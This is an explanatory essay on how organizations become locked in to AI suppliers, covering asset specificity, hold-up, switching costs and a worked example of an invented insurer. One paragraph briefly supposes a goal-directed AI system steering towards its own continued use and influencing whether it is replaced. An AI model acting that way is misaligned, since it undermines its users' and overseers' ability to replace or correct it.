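# How hard an AI system becomes to replace: asset specificity, hold-up and switching costs

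## Background: specific investments, hold-up and lock-in

Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses value when used with a different supplier or system. Economists developed the idea to explain why some firms make their own inputs while others buy them, and why a buyer who once had many suppliers to choose from can come to depend on one. It now also applies to organizations that have arranged part of their work around a particular AI model. *Asset Specificity* (Snyder, 2024), a teaching note on high-tech industries, gives the example of the Lightning plug that older iPhones use. The plug does not fit an Android phone, so Lightning cables are worth little to a household that switches from those iPhones to Android.

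Specificity is easy to confuse with sunk cost, which is money that cannot be recovered, whether or not what it bought would work with another supplier. Driving lessons are a sunk cost because the school will not refund them, but they are useful for driving any make of car, so they are no reason to keep the current one.

Leaving a supplier can be harder than joining was, because the customer keeps investing after joining. A bank account takes an afternoon to open, but ten years later the customer may have a salary, a mortgage and thirty regular payments running through it. These were easy to add one at a time, but the customer has to move them all together to leave. The switching cost is everything spent or lost in moving from one system to another, including repeated work, new approvals and disruption. If a rival bank's better rates would gain this customer $100 in all, but moving would cost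 $150 in time and missed payments, the customer stays. Lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a system although a better one exists, because the switching cost exceeds the gain. It can happen without the old system getting worse.

### From Coase to hold-up

The theory began with *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937), which asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. Inside a firm, a worker changes department because a manager orders it, not because prices have changed. Coase's answer was that using a market is costly, because people have to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow directions within limits. The firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

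Coase also noticed that the further ahead a buyer plans, the less the buyer can specify, so a long contract sets outer limits and leaves the details for later. Economists now call a contract incomplete if it does not cover every situation that may arise. A homeowner's agreement with a builder is incomplete if it has no terms for an old well found under the kitchen floor.

For decades, transaction costs explained less than they seemed to, because anyone could cite one after the fact to account for anything. Oliver Williamson made the idea testable by asking which transactions would go badly in a market. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) recounts that the answer depended on whether the investments behind a transaction were generic or specific. Ordinary market contracts usually work well for generic assets. When assets are specific, the buyer and the supplier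 depend on each other, and a gap in the contract becomes dangerous. The specific asset may be a machine, a location, a brand or a person's skills, and its specificity may not be visible at the outset. For example, people build up skills by doing the work while the contract runs.

Williamson calls the resulting change the fundamental transformation. In *Transaction cost economics* (2009), an overview for students, he describes it as a shift from many competing bidders before a contract to two mutually dependent parties after it. In UBS's *Oliver Williamson*, Oliver Hart, another Nobel laureate, illustrates it with a coal mine. Many power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so at first the mine faces a competitive market. Once one of them has built there, the mine and the plant depend mostly on each other.

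Williamson assumed that most people do what they say most of the time. Hold-up can still occur when something unforeseen happens, the stakes are large, and one side finds it profitable to insist on the letter of the contract.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give a numerical example of what the exposed party can lose. A printer installs a press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and its purchase price works out to $4,000 a day, so the printer breaks even. A second publisher nearby would pay $3,500. The first publisher can then claim to have had a bad year and offer slightly more than $3,500, and the printer does best to accept. The $2,000 difference is the quasi-rent, the value of an asset in its present use minus its value in the next best use.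 It is the most another party can extract before the owner leaves. If there were no second publisher, the printer would have to move the press elsewhere, where it is worth $1,000 a day after running costs, and the quasi-rent would rise to $3,000.

The publisher's manoeuvre is a hold-up, in which one party exploits the other's specific investment, once made, to demand better terms. A hold-up does not require a monopoly in the usual sense. Even in a town with many printers and publishers, installing the press exposes the printer. Klein and colleagues also point out that the printer can hold up the publisher. A daily newspaper cannot wait while somebody finds another press, so the printer can allege breakdowns and ask for more. An AI customer's position is closer to the publisher's in this second case, because the buyer of an AI system has often done the adapting.

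They suggest this may be why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait, generally do not. Owning the press is a case of vertical integration, bringing a supplier's activity inside the buying organization, as a restaurant does when it starts to bake its own bread. In *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, Klein (1988) later described the hold-up analysis as an extension of Coase's article. Property-rights theorists then defined ownership itself as residual control rights, the right to decide how an asset is used when the contract does not specify this. For example, a landlord has the right to decide what happens to a wall that the lease does not mention.

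The prediction that specific investments push firms towards integration has a good record. Williamson, citing other people's reviews, reported over 800 empirical tests of his theory by 2006 and called the results broadly corroborative. He was assessing his own theory, however, and all of those tests predate the AI systems discussed here. Harada (2026), in *The asset specificity dilemma and emergence of general purpose technologies*, raises an objection to the advice usually drawn from the theory. The paper models a firm whose specialized knowledge may become useful far beyond the original transaction if the firm keeps investing. In some conditions, a firm that integrates early to protect what it has gives up that larger gain. Harada supports the model with historical illustrations and does not test it on data, but it is a reason not to treat every specific investment as a mistake.

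### Switching costs and path dependence

Research following Williamson mostly concerns two firms and the contract between them. A separate literature covers sellers with many customers who would find it a nuisance to leave. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the examples of changing banks, learning a new software package and abandoning an airline's frequent-flyer scheme. In each case, he argues, the customer has made an investment specific to the current seller and would have to make it again with a new one. A switching cost is therefore largely asset specificity seen from the customer's side, but the idea is broader because it also includes disruption and the loss of accumulated rewards.

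*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the field, covers switching costs together with network effects. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as with the telephone. The difference between them matters when judging dependence, because switching costs bind a customer through its own past choices and network effects through other people's. An organization whose AI system works only with the organization's own files may face a high switching cost and no network effect.

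An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge. George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he was used to that width from coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes now use this gauge, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. None of Stephenson's equipment is still in service, but the gauge persists because new wheels must fit old track and new track must fit old wheels.

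David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gives the best-known example of lock-in, the typewriter keyboard. By the 1890s manufacturers could change a machine's layout cheaply, but typists who had learned QWERTY could not easily relearn, so the manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists. It matters a good deal for AI that the users' habits were harder to change than the hardware. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis deny that a much better keyboard lost out. Puffert reports their finding that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak layout were dubious, and that other studies put its advantage at two to six per cent at most. They may well be right about Dvorak, but David's point about habits does not depend on which layout was better.

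### What an organization buys when it buys AI

Buying an AI system involves several purchases, some harder to reverse than others. The European Union's AI Act separates the model from the system. Recital 97, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats models as essential components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission extends this distinction to AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and some form of interface.

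A trained AI model is made up of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Most customers don't have the weights. They buy access to a model on the supplier's machines, usually through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets their software send requests to the model. The supplier can withdraw this access or raise its price. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run, under a licence that may restrict how they use it. Customers who have downloaded the weights can keep running the model even if the supplier stops offering it or raises the price.

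Many engineers call the agent software around the model a harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses for writing software and found the same seven parts in nearly all of them: a loop that alternates between consulting the model and acting, a connection to model suppliers, a set of tools, a memory, safety controls and permissions, a way to coordinate several agents, and a way for users to add extensions. The smallest harness has about 100 lines of code and leaves out coordination by design, while the largest have about a million lines.

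The choice of harness matters apart from the choice of model. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports an experiment in which one fairly small model (27 billion parameters) completed the same software task under each of seven harnesses, at costs that differed by a factor of 139. A customer who changes the harness but keeps the model may therefore see a very different bill. The experiment used only one task, which was within the model's reach, so it does not show that models are interchangeable on harder work. Some harnesses also make switching easier. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex includes a tool for importing sessions and settings from Anthropic's rival, Claude Code, and that an open-source program called OpenHands can run either of them as an interchangeable part.

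Organizations also develop workflows around the software, including who checks the output, which cases go to a person, and what the staff have learned to distrust. Spending on these is complementary investment, meaning spending on processes, skills, data and organization that makes a technology productive. Piano lessons are a complementary investment in a piano, but they also work on any other piano, and a good part of what an organization learns about using AI may transfer to other systems in the same way. How much transfers is partly up to the organization. Williamson noted that specificity is a design variable, which a buyer can reduce by accepting some loss of performance. For example, a team can word its instructions so that several models follow them tolerably, and forgo any gains from tuning them to one.

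According to *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), a firm that builds its own software with AI, instead of buying a finished application, exchanges dependence on the application's vendor for dependence on AI infrastructure. The paper considers this dependence milder because several providers offer comparable capabilities and the code remains portable. That seems right for a firm whose main asset is its code. It is less obviously right for a firm whose main asset is several years of staff practice with a particular model's behavior, which puts it in the same position as the typists discussed earlier.

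Unlike the assets in the older examples, an AI system may be goal-directed, meaning that its behaviour reliably steers towards some outcome and adapts when obstructed, as a satnav finds a new route after a missed turn. Calling a system goal-directed does not imply that it is conscious. A printing press does nothing to influence who hires it, and Williamson's assumptions about self-interest concern only the people on either side of the contract. If an AI system steered towards its own continued use, a theory with two parties and an inert asset would leave out the system's influence on whether it is replaced.

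### Four kinds of replacement

"Replacing the AI" can mean four different projects, and a cost estimate is of little use unless readers know which one it covers.

| Replacement | What changes | What usually carries over | What usually needs new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new version of the same model | The model | Contract, agent software, most workflows | Tests, and instructions tuned to the old version |
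| Another supplier's model | Model, access and contract | Most workflows, and the agent software if it accepts other models | Tests, instructions, legal and security approvals |
| Another whole product | Model, access, contract and agent software | The organization's records and its staff's knowledge of the task | Connections to other systems, training, approvals, many workflows |
| A return to human work | Everything | Records and written rules | Hiring, training and manual procedures |

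A customer who buys access to an AI system may not get to choose when a new version replaces the old one, even though this looks like the simplest kind of replacement. Returning to human work is at the other extreme, and its cost depends heavily on whether the people who used to do the job are still employed. An organization that keeps some of them, or keeps a second model tested and approved, holds a real option, which is the right, without the obligation, to take a business action later, such as replacing a system. Similarly, a tenant with a break clause may leave in the third year or stay, and the clause has some value either way.

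### An invented insurer

Suppose an insurer pays one supplier $4m a year for an AI system that handles claims. The insurer has spent $10m adapting to the system and expects to use it for four more years. At the present price, the remaining fees come to $16m without discounting. The insurer and all its figures are invented.

The $10m is the figure most likely to mislead, because it measures what the insurer spent on adaptation rather than what it would lose by leaving. Some of the money may have gone on writing down claims rules that experienced staff knew but had never recorded, which any later system or new employee could use. Some may have gone on instructions written around the current model's particular mistakes, and those instructions would be worthless with another model. All of that money is sunk, but only the instructions tie the insurer to its supplier. Leaving could also cost more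 than $10m if the insurer had to run two systems side by side during the move or rehire claims handlers it had let go.

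## Finding the point at which an AI purchase stops being competitive

The insurer became dependent on its supplier only after signing the contract. When it invited bids, it had not trained staff on any particular model or written instructions for one, so a supplier that asked too much would have lost the business. The later change from many bidders to two parties that depend on each other is called the fundamental transformation. An AI procurement usually goes through bids, a pilot, integration and renewal, and the buyer's bargaining position weakens along the way.

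During bidding, competition from rivals limits what a supplier can demand on every term, including those nobody is thinking about yet. A supplier that wants the contract may agree to limit its fee increases in year three, because it could lose the sale by refusing. If the insurer waits until year three to ask for the limit, the supplier has much less reason to agree.

The pilot is a trial on a limited batch of real work. Little money changes hands, but the supplier's engineers learn how the insurer settles claims, and the insurer's staff learn what errors the supplier's model makes. If the insurer pilots only one system, the runner-up has only a sales presentation to support its bid. Piloting two systems side by side leaves the insurer with two informed bidders when the trial ends.

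Most of the change from a competitive purchase to dependence on one supplier happens during integration, when programmers connect the system to the claims records, the compliance department approves only this system, and claims handlers stop practising the old procedure.

Williamson points out that the field of bidders stays small both while a contract runs and when it comes up for renewal. A rival has to beat the incumbent by enough to cover the cost of moving. Three bids at renewal are therefore weak evidence of competition unless the buyer adds that cost to each outsider's price. The buyer can also test for competition at any earlier stage by estimating the cost of handing the job to the runner-up next month. The purchase has stopped being competitive once that cost exceeds the most a rival could plausibly cut from its price over the life of the contract.

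### Which kinds of specificity apply to AI

Williamson lists six sources of specificity: site, physical assets, human skills, dedicated assets, brand names and timing. They carry over to AI unevenly.

Of the types of asset specificity, human specificity applies best to AI. A claims handler learns that the model misreads handwritten dates, and an engineer learns which wording stops it from inventing policy numbers. This knowledge may be useless with another model.

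Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, a review of the evidence, also count assets as specific when their absence at a particular moment can hold up production. The insurer receives claims every day, so it cannot wait nine months for a replacement system, just as the daily newspaper could not wait for another press.

Physical specificity usually means tools, such as a die that stamps one car part. A customer that rents access to a model owns few such tools, and one that buys its own chips can generally run other models on them. The closest counterpart is a fine-tuned model, which has had extra training on the customer's own examples. If the supplier holds the weights, the customer cannot take the tuned model with it when it switches. It keeps the examples but has to pay for the training again.

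Site specificity is slight in AI purchases. A power station beside a coal mine saves on transport, but a request to an AI model travels over a network, so distance hardly affects its cost. The closest equivalent is a large store of data in one company's cloud, which takes time and money to move. Brand specificity arises if the insurer advertises its service under the model's name, and the insurer can avoid it by giving the service a name of its own.

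Dedicated assets are investments that a supplier would not have made without one customer's promised purchases. An AI company might build a data centre for a very large buyer, but not for an insurer paying $4m a year. The insurer is therefore in a weaker position than the power plant in Hart's coal example, where the mine also needs the plant. If the insurer leaves, the AI supplier loses the profit on one account and can use the same computers for another customer the next day, but the insurer has to rebuild part of its claims operation.

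### What the insurer stands to lose

Replacing the system would cost the insurer $8m, made up of $6m of repeated work and $2m of disruption. Suppose a rival offers an equally good system for the same $4m a year. Over the four remaining years, leaving would cost $16m in fees plus the $8m, or $24m in all. Staying costs four times whatever the present supplier charges, so the two options are equal at $6m a year:

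highest fee worth paying = rival's fee + (replacement cost ÷ years remaining) = $4m + ($8m ÷ 4) = $6m

At $5.9m a year, staying costs the insurer $23.6m, which is still less than leaving would cost. The supplier can therefore raise its fee by almost half before the insurer would save money by leaving. The $8m is the quasi-rent on the insurer's adaptation. It is less than the $10m the insurer originally spent because only $6m of that work would need repeating. The ceiling also depends on the rival's price. If the rival charged $3m a year, the ceiling would fall to $5m a year.

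The cost of moving may not shrink as time passes. If it stays at $8m, the ceiling rises as fewer years remain, and with two years left it would be $4m plus half of $8m, or $8m a year. Suppose the insurer accepts a fee of almost $6m, believing the new price is permanent. It pays nearly $4m extra over two years. The supplier then raises the fee to almost $8m, and the insurer pays nearly $8m extra over the last two. The total is almost $12m, whereas leaving at the start would have cost $8m. An insurer that saw this coming would leave at once or insist on a price for all four years, since a one-year price freeze would not help much.

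### Hold-up without a price rise

The same calculation applies to changes in terms other than price. A supplier can narrow the permitted uses, lower the rate limits (caps on usage in a given period), withdraw a model or answer support requests more slowly. If slower support forces the insurer to hire people at $1.5m a year, the insurer will stay, because leaving costs the equivalent of $2m a year. A contract that fixes only the fee leaves the supplier free to make any of these changes. For some customers the permitted uses matter more than the price, as they did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

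Many unwelcome changes by a supplier are not hold-up, so it helps to check whether the supplier's own costs explain the change and whether new customers get the same terms. A supplier that is exploiting dependence has reason to treat new customers better than existing ones, because new customers can still go elsewhere.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5 Preview from its API does not look like hold-up. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it gave developers three months' notice that it would switch off GPT-4.5 on 14 July. GPT-4.5 was very expensive to run, and OpenAI had said at its launch that it might not keep offering it through the API. The suggested replacement cost far less, so OpenAI was not using customers' investments to get better terms from them. Still, anyone who had tuned instructions to GPT-4.5 had to test and perhaps rewrite them by a date that OpenAI chose.

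Anthropic's weekly limits are a harder case. In July 2025 the company told Claude subscribers that it would cap their weekly use from 28 August. It said that some people were running its programming tool, Claude Code, around the clock, and that others were sharing or reselling accounts. It expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. The caps were mainly a response to cost, since they applied to new subscribers too, and a flat monthly fee loses money on someone who uses the service constantly. But the heaviest users were probably also the ones who had arranged most of their work around the tool. For them, the caps had much the same effect as a price rise after they had committed to it.

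### How the theory has fared in tests

Researchers rarely get to watch a hold-up. They have mostly tested the theory indirectly, by checking whether firms take precautions where it predicts danger.

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, examined 133 components used by Ford and General Motors in 1976. They counted a component as made in-house if the company produced at least 80% of it. To measure specialized know-how, they had a design engineer rate the engineering effort behind each component on a ten-point scale; these ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with a second engineer's. The companies were more likely to make a component themselves if it had taken more effort to develop, even after allowing for differences between the two companies and for whether the part was generic. The paper's conclusion attributes this to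 the "exploitable first-mover advantage" that a supplier gains by doing the development work before production (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers*, 2022). An AI supplier whose engineers design the pilot is in a similar position.

A firm that does not want to make the input itself can protect itself with a longer contract. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. His measures of specificity included whether the power plant was beside the mine, which region the coal came from (a proxy for how closely the plant's equipment matched its coal) and how much coal the plant bought each year. Where specific investments mattered more, the two sides signed longer contracts and relied less on repeated bargaining.

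Later work on coal mostly agrees. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, confirmed the effect for physical investments but found the opposite for their measure of dedicated assets. Some of what looks like protection against hold-up may be insurance against price swings. Jha's study of American power plants from 1983 to 1997, summarized by mining.com in *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants*, found that plants facing more uncertain spot prices signed longer contracts and paid more for contract coal. Buying everything on the spot market would have saved the plants $2.9bn a year on average.

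Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a company that already makes a part itself takes less risk in giving it an unusual design. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, partly avoided this problem by studying a change that the utilities had not chosen, the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990. The study used a difference-in-difference design, which compares the change over time in a group that a law affects with the change in a group it affects less. Kacker found that reduced specificity led to shorter, fixed-price contracts, as the theory predicts.

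Lafontaine and Slade collected the tests of whether asset specificity leads firms to integrate. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table because they measured several kinds of specificity.

| Kind of specificity | Studies | More integration | Of these, statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Human | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Dedicated | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Site | 3 | 2 | 1 |
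| Timing | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The one contrary result for human skills came from shoe manufacturers deciding whether to run their own shops, which is a different decision from whether to make an input. Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of the evidence "overwhelming", and the two kinds of specificity that carry over best to AI, human skills and timing, are well supported. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Most of the studies compare transactions at a single date, and many rely on managers' own ratings. A rating of engineering effort may also reflect how complicated a part is, which is a separate reason to make it in-house. In the theory, trouble comes from specificity combined with an incomplete contract, but very few studies tested the two together.

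The tests are also a poor guide to whether a customer should own its AI supplier. Property-rights theory, unlike Williamson's, predicts that integration can make things worse when the supplier's own investment matters most. A supplier owned by its customer expects to keep less of the gain from improving its product, so it may invest less in improving it. Lafontaine and Slade cite a study of British manufacturing by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found less integration where suppliers did more research and development. AI companies do a lot of research and development, so in this respect they are probably more like those suppliers than like makers of car parts.

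These studies also don't measure how often suppliers demand more from dependent customers, or how much more. They show that firms take precautions against it. The most it would be worth the insurer paying is $6m a year, but the car and coal data can't be used to predict what it will actually pay.

### The dispute over Fisher Body

In the most famous supposed hold-up, the victim was the customer. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued in 1978 that the exclusive deal protected Fisher, which had to invest in equipment for GM's models, but then left GM open to hold-up. Demand for closed bodies grew far more than either side expected. The price was Fisher's cost plus 17.6%, so Fisher had little reason to economize, and by their account it also refused to put its plants next to GM's. GM bought the rest of Fisher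 in 1926.

Coase rejected this story in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, the Fisher brothers held senior positions at GM, and Fisher had in fact built plants close to GM's. He found no sign of a hold-up. In *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000), Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber also concluded that the two companies had trusted each other, and that GM bought the rest of Fisher to coordinate production better.

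Klein replied in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000) that the 60% stake had not given GM control. The terms of the agreement partly support him. According to *Contracting on time*, a paper on dates and durations in contracts that draws on Coase's account, the Fisher brothers received half the voting rights for five years, and the exclusive arrangement ran for ten. Klein also pointed to Flint, Michigan, where Fisher was slow to build a plant for GM's Buick division. In his view, the contract had prevented one hold-up but made another possible once demand exceeded what it provided for.

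Coase's objections are too strong for Fisher Body to count as a proven hold-up. Lafontaine and Slade leave the case out of their tables because most of the articles on it are qualitative. Klein's point about contracts is still worth taking seriously for AI, where prices and capabilities change much faster than car bodies did. An insurer that agreed to use one supplier exclusively for four years at a fixed fee would be protected from a price rise, but it couldn't switch if a rival halved its price in the second year.

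### Reputation and the competition for new customers

Suppliers also have reasons not to use their power. Exploiting one customer may drive away others, and Klein argued that a firm resorts to hold-up only when it would gain more than it would lose in future business.

The insurer's figures give an idea of the size of this restraint. By charging almost $6m a year, the supplier would gain nearly $8m over four years. If half of a $4m fee is profit, a prospective customer of the same size is worth $8m over the same period, so losing just one because of the story would cancel the gain. The supplier also has to guess the insurer's replacement cost, and if it guesses too high, the insurer leaves and the supplier loses the profit on the original $4m as well. A supplier that is growing quickly and wants new customers should therefore stop well short of the ceiling.

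There is a little evidence of this sort of trust in the coal market, where Kerkvliet and Shogren found that utilities and mines that had dealt with each other before signed shorter contracts. They may have felt less need for protection, although experience could also have taught them what they needed from each other.

Reputation restrains a supplier best when outsiders can see what it did. Everyone can see a change to a published price list, but outsiders can't see a fee negotiated in private or a support team that takes three days to answer. Reputation also has less effect on a supplier that is short of money or no longer expects to win many new customers.

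Rivals can help more directly by paying for part of the move. If a rival offered the insurer $3m towards its replacement cost, the insurer would have to pay only $5m itself, and the highest fee worth paying would fall from $6m to $5.25m a year. The insurer would then depend on the rival. Whether suppliers later recover the cost of such offers depends on how they price across the whole market.

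## Counting the investments made around an AI system

The insurer's $8m exposure rests on an estimate that it would have to repeat $6m of its adaptation work with another supplier. That figure isn't in its accounts, which record spending by department and year, so the month a claims manager spent teaching colleagues to use the system appears only as a month's salary. To find out what ties it to the supplier, the insurer has to list what it has built around the system and sort the items by what each depends on.

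### Making the inventory

The easiest way to count these investments is to follow one piece of work from beginning to end. The insurer could trace a single claim from arrival to payment and write down everything that someone made, learned, approved or stopped doing because of the AI system. This would include things that no department would report, such as a private list of known errors that two claims handlers share.

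Sorting the list takes up to three questions per item. Would the item still work if the supplier released a new version of the model? If not, it is specific to the version. If so, would it also work with another supplier's model? If not, it is specific to the supplier. If so, would it be of any use without AI? If not, it is specific to AI in general. The insurer should then note what replacing each item would cost today. The original cost is only a rough guide, because a job often goes faster the second time.

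The results will usually look something like this, although contracts and software differ.

| Item | Usually specific to | What survives a change of supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The version, where they correct its mistakes | The organization's own rules |
| Agent workflows | The supplier, if they rely on its tools | The order of the steps |
| Test sets | AI in general | Nearly everything |
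| Stored memory | The supplier | Whatever the customer can export |
| Fine-tuning | The version | The training examples |
| Staff knowledge of typical errors | The version | The habit of checking |
| Approvals | The supplier, sometimes the version | Much of the paperwork |
| Job design and headcount | AI in general | Most of the new arrangement |

Many items need splitting before anyone can sort them. A prompt, the written instructions a model receives with a task, might contain nine pages of the insurer's claims rules and one page of warnings about handwritten dates. The rules would help any model, but the warnings may help only the current one.

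A test set is a collection of past cases with known right answers. With a good one, the insurer can run a rival model on a thousand old claims and see where it goes wrong, which makes everything else on the list cheaper to replace. But if the "right answers" are just the current model's outputs, the test will count a rival's answer as wrong whenever it differs from them, even if it is correct.

Stored memory is the notes an AI system keeps from earlier work, such as a note that a certain garage tends to invoice twice. Another model can use these notes if the insurer can export them as ordinary text. Approvals also need checking, because a compliance department may have approved a supplier, one version of its model, or a way of using AI with any model.

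An engineer can check the sorting of prompts and workflows by connecting another supplier's model for a day, changing nothing else, and running fifty old claims through it. This trial won't reveal much about approvals or staff knowledge, so the insurer has to estimate those by asking the people involved.

### Why sunk and specific costs differ

The insurer spent $10m on adaptation. Of this, $4m went on cleaned data, test cases and a redesigned claims process, which would keep their value with any supplier. The other $6m went on things that would not keep their value if the insurer switched. All $10m is sunk, but only the $6m weakens the insurer's bargaining position with its supplier.

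An investment can also be specific without being sunk. The insurer can't use a refundable deposit with the supplier to pay anyone else, but it gets the deposit back if it leaves, so the deposit is no reason to stay.

Mistaking either for the other can be expensive. Suppose the insurer counts the whole $10m as a loss and adds the $2m of disruption, so it thinks leaving costs $12m. With four years remaining, it will accept a fee of up to $7m a year, when it should leave once the fee exceeds $6m. At a fee of $6.8m, this mistake would cost it $3.2m over the four years.

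The opposite mistake is to ignore the $10m because it has already been spent. Past spending is irrelevant, but the insurer would have to spend $6m again if it left. If it counted only the $2m of disruption, it would leave over a fee of $4.6m and spend $8m to avoid paying $2.4m.

Separating version-specific items from supplier-specific ones helps the insurer decide when to invite bids. Suppose $2m of the $6m is specific to the current version, which the supplier then withdraws. The insurer must now spend that $2m even if it stays, so leaving costs only $6m more than staying, and the highest fee worth paying falls from $6m to $5.5m a year. A forced upgrade is therefore a good time to invite bids.

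### The cost of returning to human work

If the insurer has dismissed 80 claims handlers, recruiting and training replacements at $50,000 each would add $4m, before wages, to the cost of returning to human work. The $8m excludes this rehiring cost because a rival's AI system would not need the handlers either. It would matter if no other AI system were acceptable, for instance because a regulator objected to all of them. Some of the work that any AI supplier could have used, such as the redesigned process, might then lose its value too.

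Rehiring may not bring back the old standard of work. Using US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues found in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) that productivity tended to fall at first when plants adopted AI. At older plants, dropping management practices that had worked could explain roughly half of the loss. The AI in that study mostly did not write text, but a claims department could lose its working methods in the same way. Individual skills may fade as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of programmers at one company, cites earlier evidence that sustained reliance on AI can weaken people's ability to evaluate and correct its output.

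Most firms have not cut enough staff to face this problem. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives. Those at large firms expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026. But the executives also expected routine clerical jobs' share of employment to fall by more than two percentage points over three years, mostly at large firms. Claims handling involves a lot of this work, so an insurer could lose the staff who could do the work instead of AI, even while national employment barely changes.

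Some firms have never had people do the work their AI system does. *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper on American startups, reports that those built around AI are 25% smaller than others in the same industry and cohort, with shares of entry-level workers and managers each about 15% lower. A company that has used AI to handle claims since its first day has no former claims handlers to rehire or old manual to reuse. Its cost would probably be more than $50,000 per person, because it would have to design the work as well as hire people to do it.

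### How large complementary investments are

Economists began measuring complementary investment partly because computers seemed to do so little for productivity in the 1980s. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) attribute part of this kind of puzzle to what official statistics leave out. Suppose a retailer pays its staff for a year to redesign how it takes orders. The statistics count their wages as a cost but don't count the new process as something the retailer produced, so productivity appears to fall. Later the process brings in sales, but the investment that created it was never recorded, so productivity appears to grow faster than it does. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, forming a J.

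The model concerns total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital that went into it. For one kind of investment, the yearly error is:

understatement of productivity growth = (installed value per dollar − 1) × (investment ÷ output) × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

The installed value of a dollar of measured investment includes the unmeasured work that accompanies it. Suppose each dollar of software is worth $10 once installed, so $9 is unmeasured. If software investment is 2% of output and grows five percentage points a year faster than capital, the statistics understate productivity growth by 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points a year. The error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate, however large the unmeasured part is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no net error for research and development, although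 each dollar of it was associated with two or three dollars of market value, because firms had been investing in it steadily for decades.

"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that, counting the intangible investments made around computer hardware and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. The 2018 version put the gap at 22%, which suggests how much the estimate depends on the details of the method.

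Nobody can observe the installed value directly, so economists infer it from share prices. If one company has $1m more in computers than an otherwise similar company, and investors value it at $10m more, the remaining $9m should be the value of whatever came with the computers, such as training and new procedures. Researchers make this comparison statistically across many companies. Brynjolfsson and Yang's *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments* used eight years of data on over 1,000 American firms and found that an extra dollar of computer capital was associated with up to ten dollars of market value. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* (2000) suggested that conventional figures might understate the total capital associated with computers by a factor of five or more.

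*Intangible Assets* (Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002) later gave an estimate as high as $11.80 per dollar. The 2018 version of the J-curve paper reports that this estimate had a standard error of about $4, so the data were compatible with anything from roughly $4 to $20. The J-curve paper had no comparable company-level data on software and hardware, and its assumption of $10 was based on this estimate.

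The method also assumes that investors price companies correctly, and well-run companies may both buy more computers and be worth more for unrelated reasons. The figure includes the disruption of installing new equipment quickly, which is a cost of growth and leaves no asset behind. For AI, the 2018 version could only work backwards from the shortfall in US growth in 2017. To explain the whole shortfall, hidden investment would have to be about 2.7 to 4.1 times measured corporate AI investment. The 2018 version describes this as plausible for that year but not for earlier ones, when firms were spending much less on AI.

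Even an exact multiplier would not measure how dependent the insurer is on its supplier. Share prices reflect what a process is worth in its present use, but dependence is determined by how much of that value the insurer would lose by switching suppliers. The multiplier also applies to computers that a company owns, whereas the insurer rents its AI system. Multiplying its $4m annual fee by ten would give an estimated investment of $40m, four times what it actually spent.

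### Evidence from firms using AI

Firms now usually rent their AI. In a supplementary survey by Baslandze and colleagues, large firms expected to put 55% of their 2026 AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, 31% into developing their own systems, and 13% into hardware. Companies usually record the first category as a running expense, so little of it appears in measures of capital. In a later column, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) describe most adopters as renting intangible capital from their AI suppliers.

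The amounts vary widely. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked American firms for their total AI spending, including worker training and IT support. It averaged $1,358 per employee in 2025, and firms expected it to average $2,068 in 2026. But more than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. A firm near the median probably has little built around its AI system and might be able to list it all in an afternoon. Neither survey separates out the work that would survive a change of supplier.

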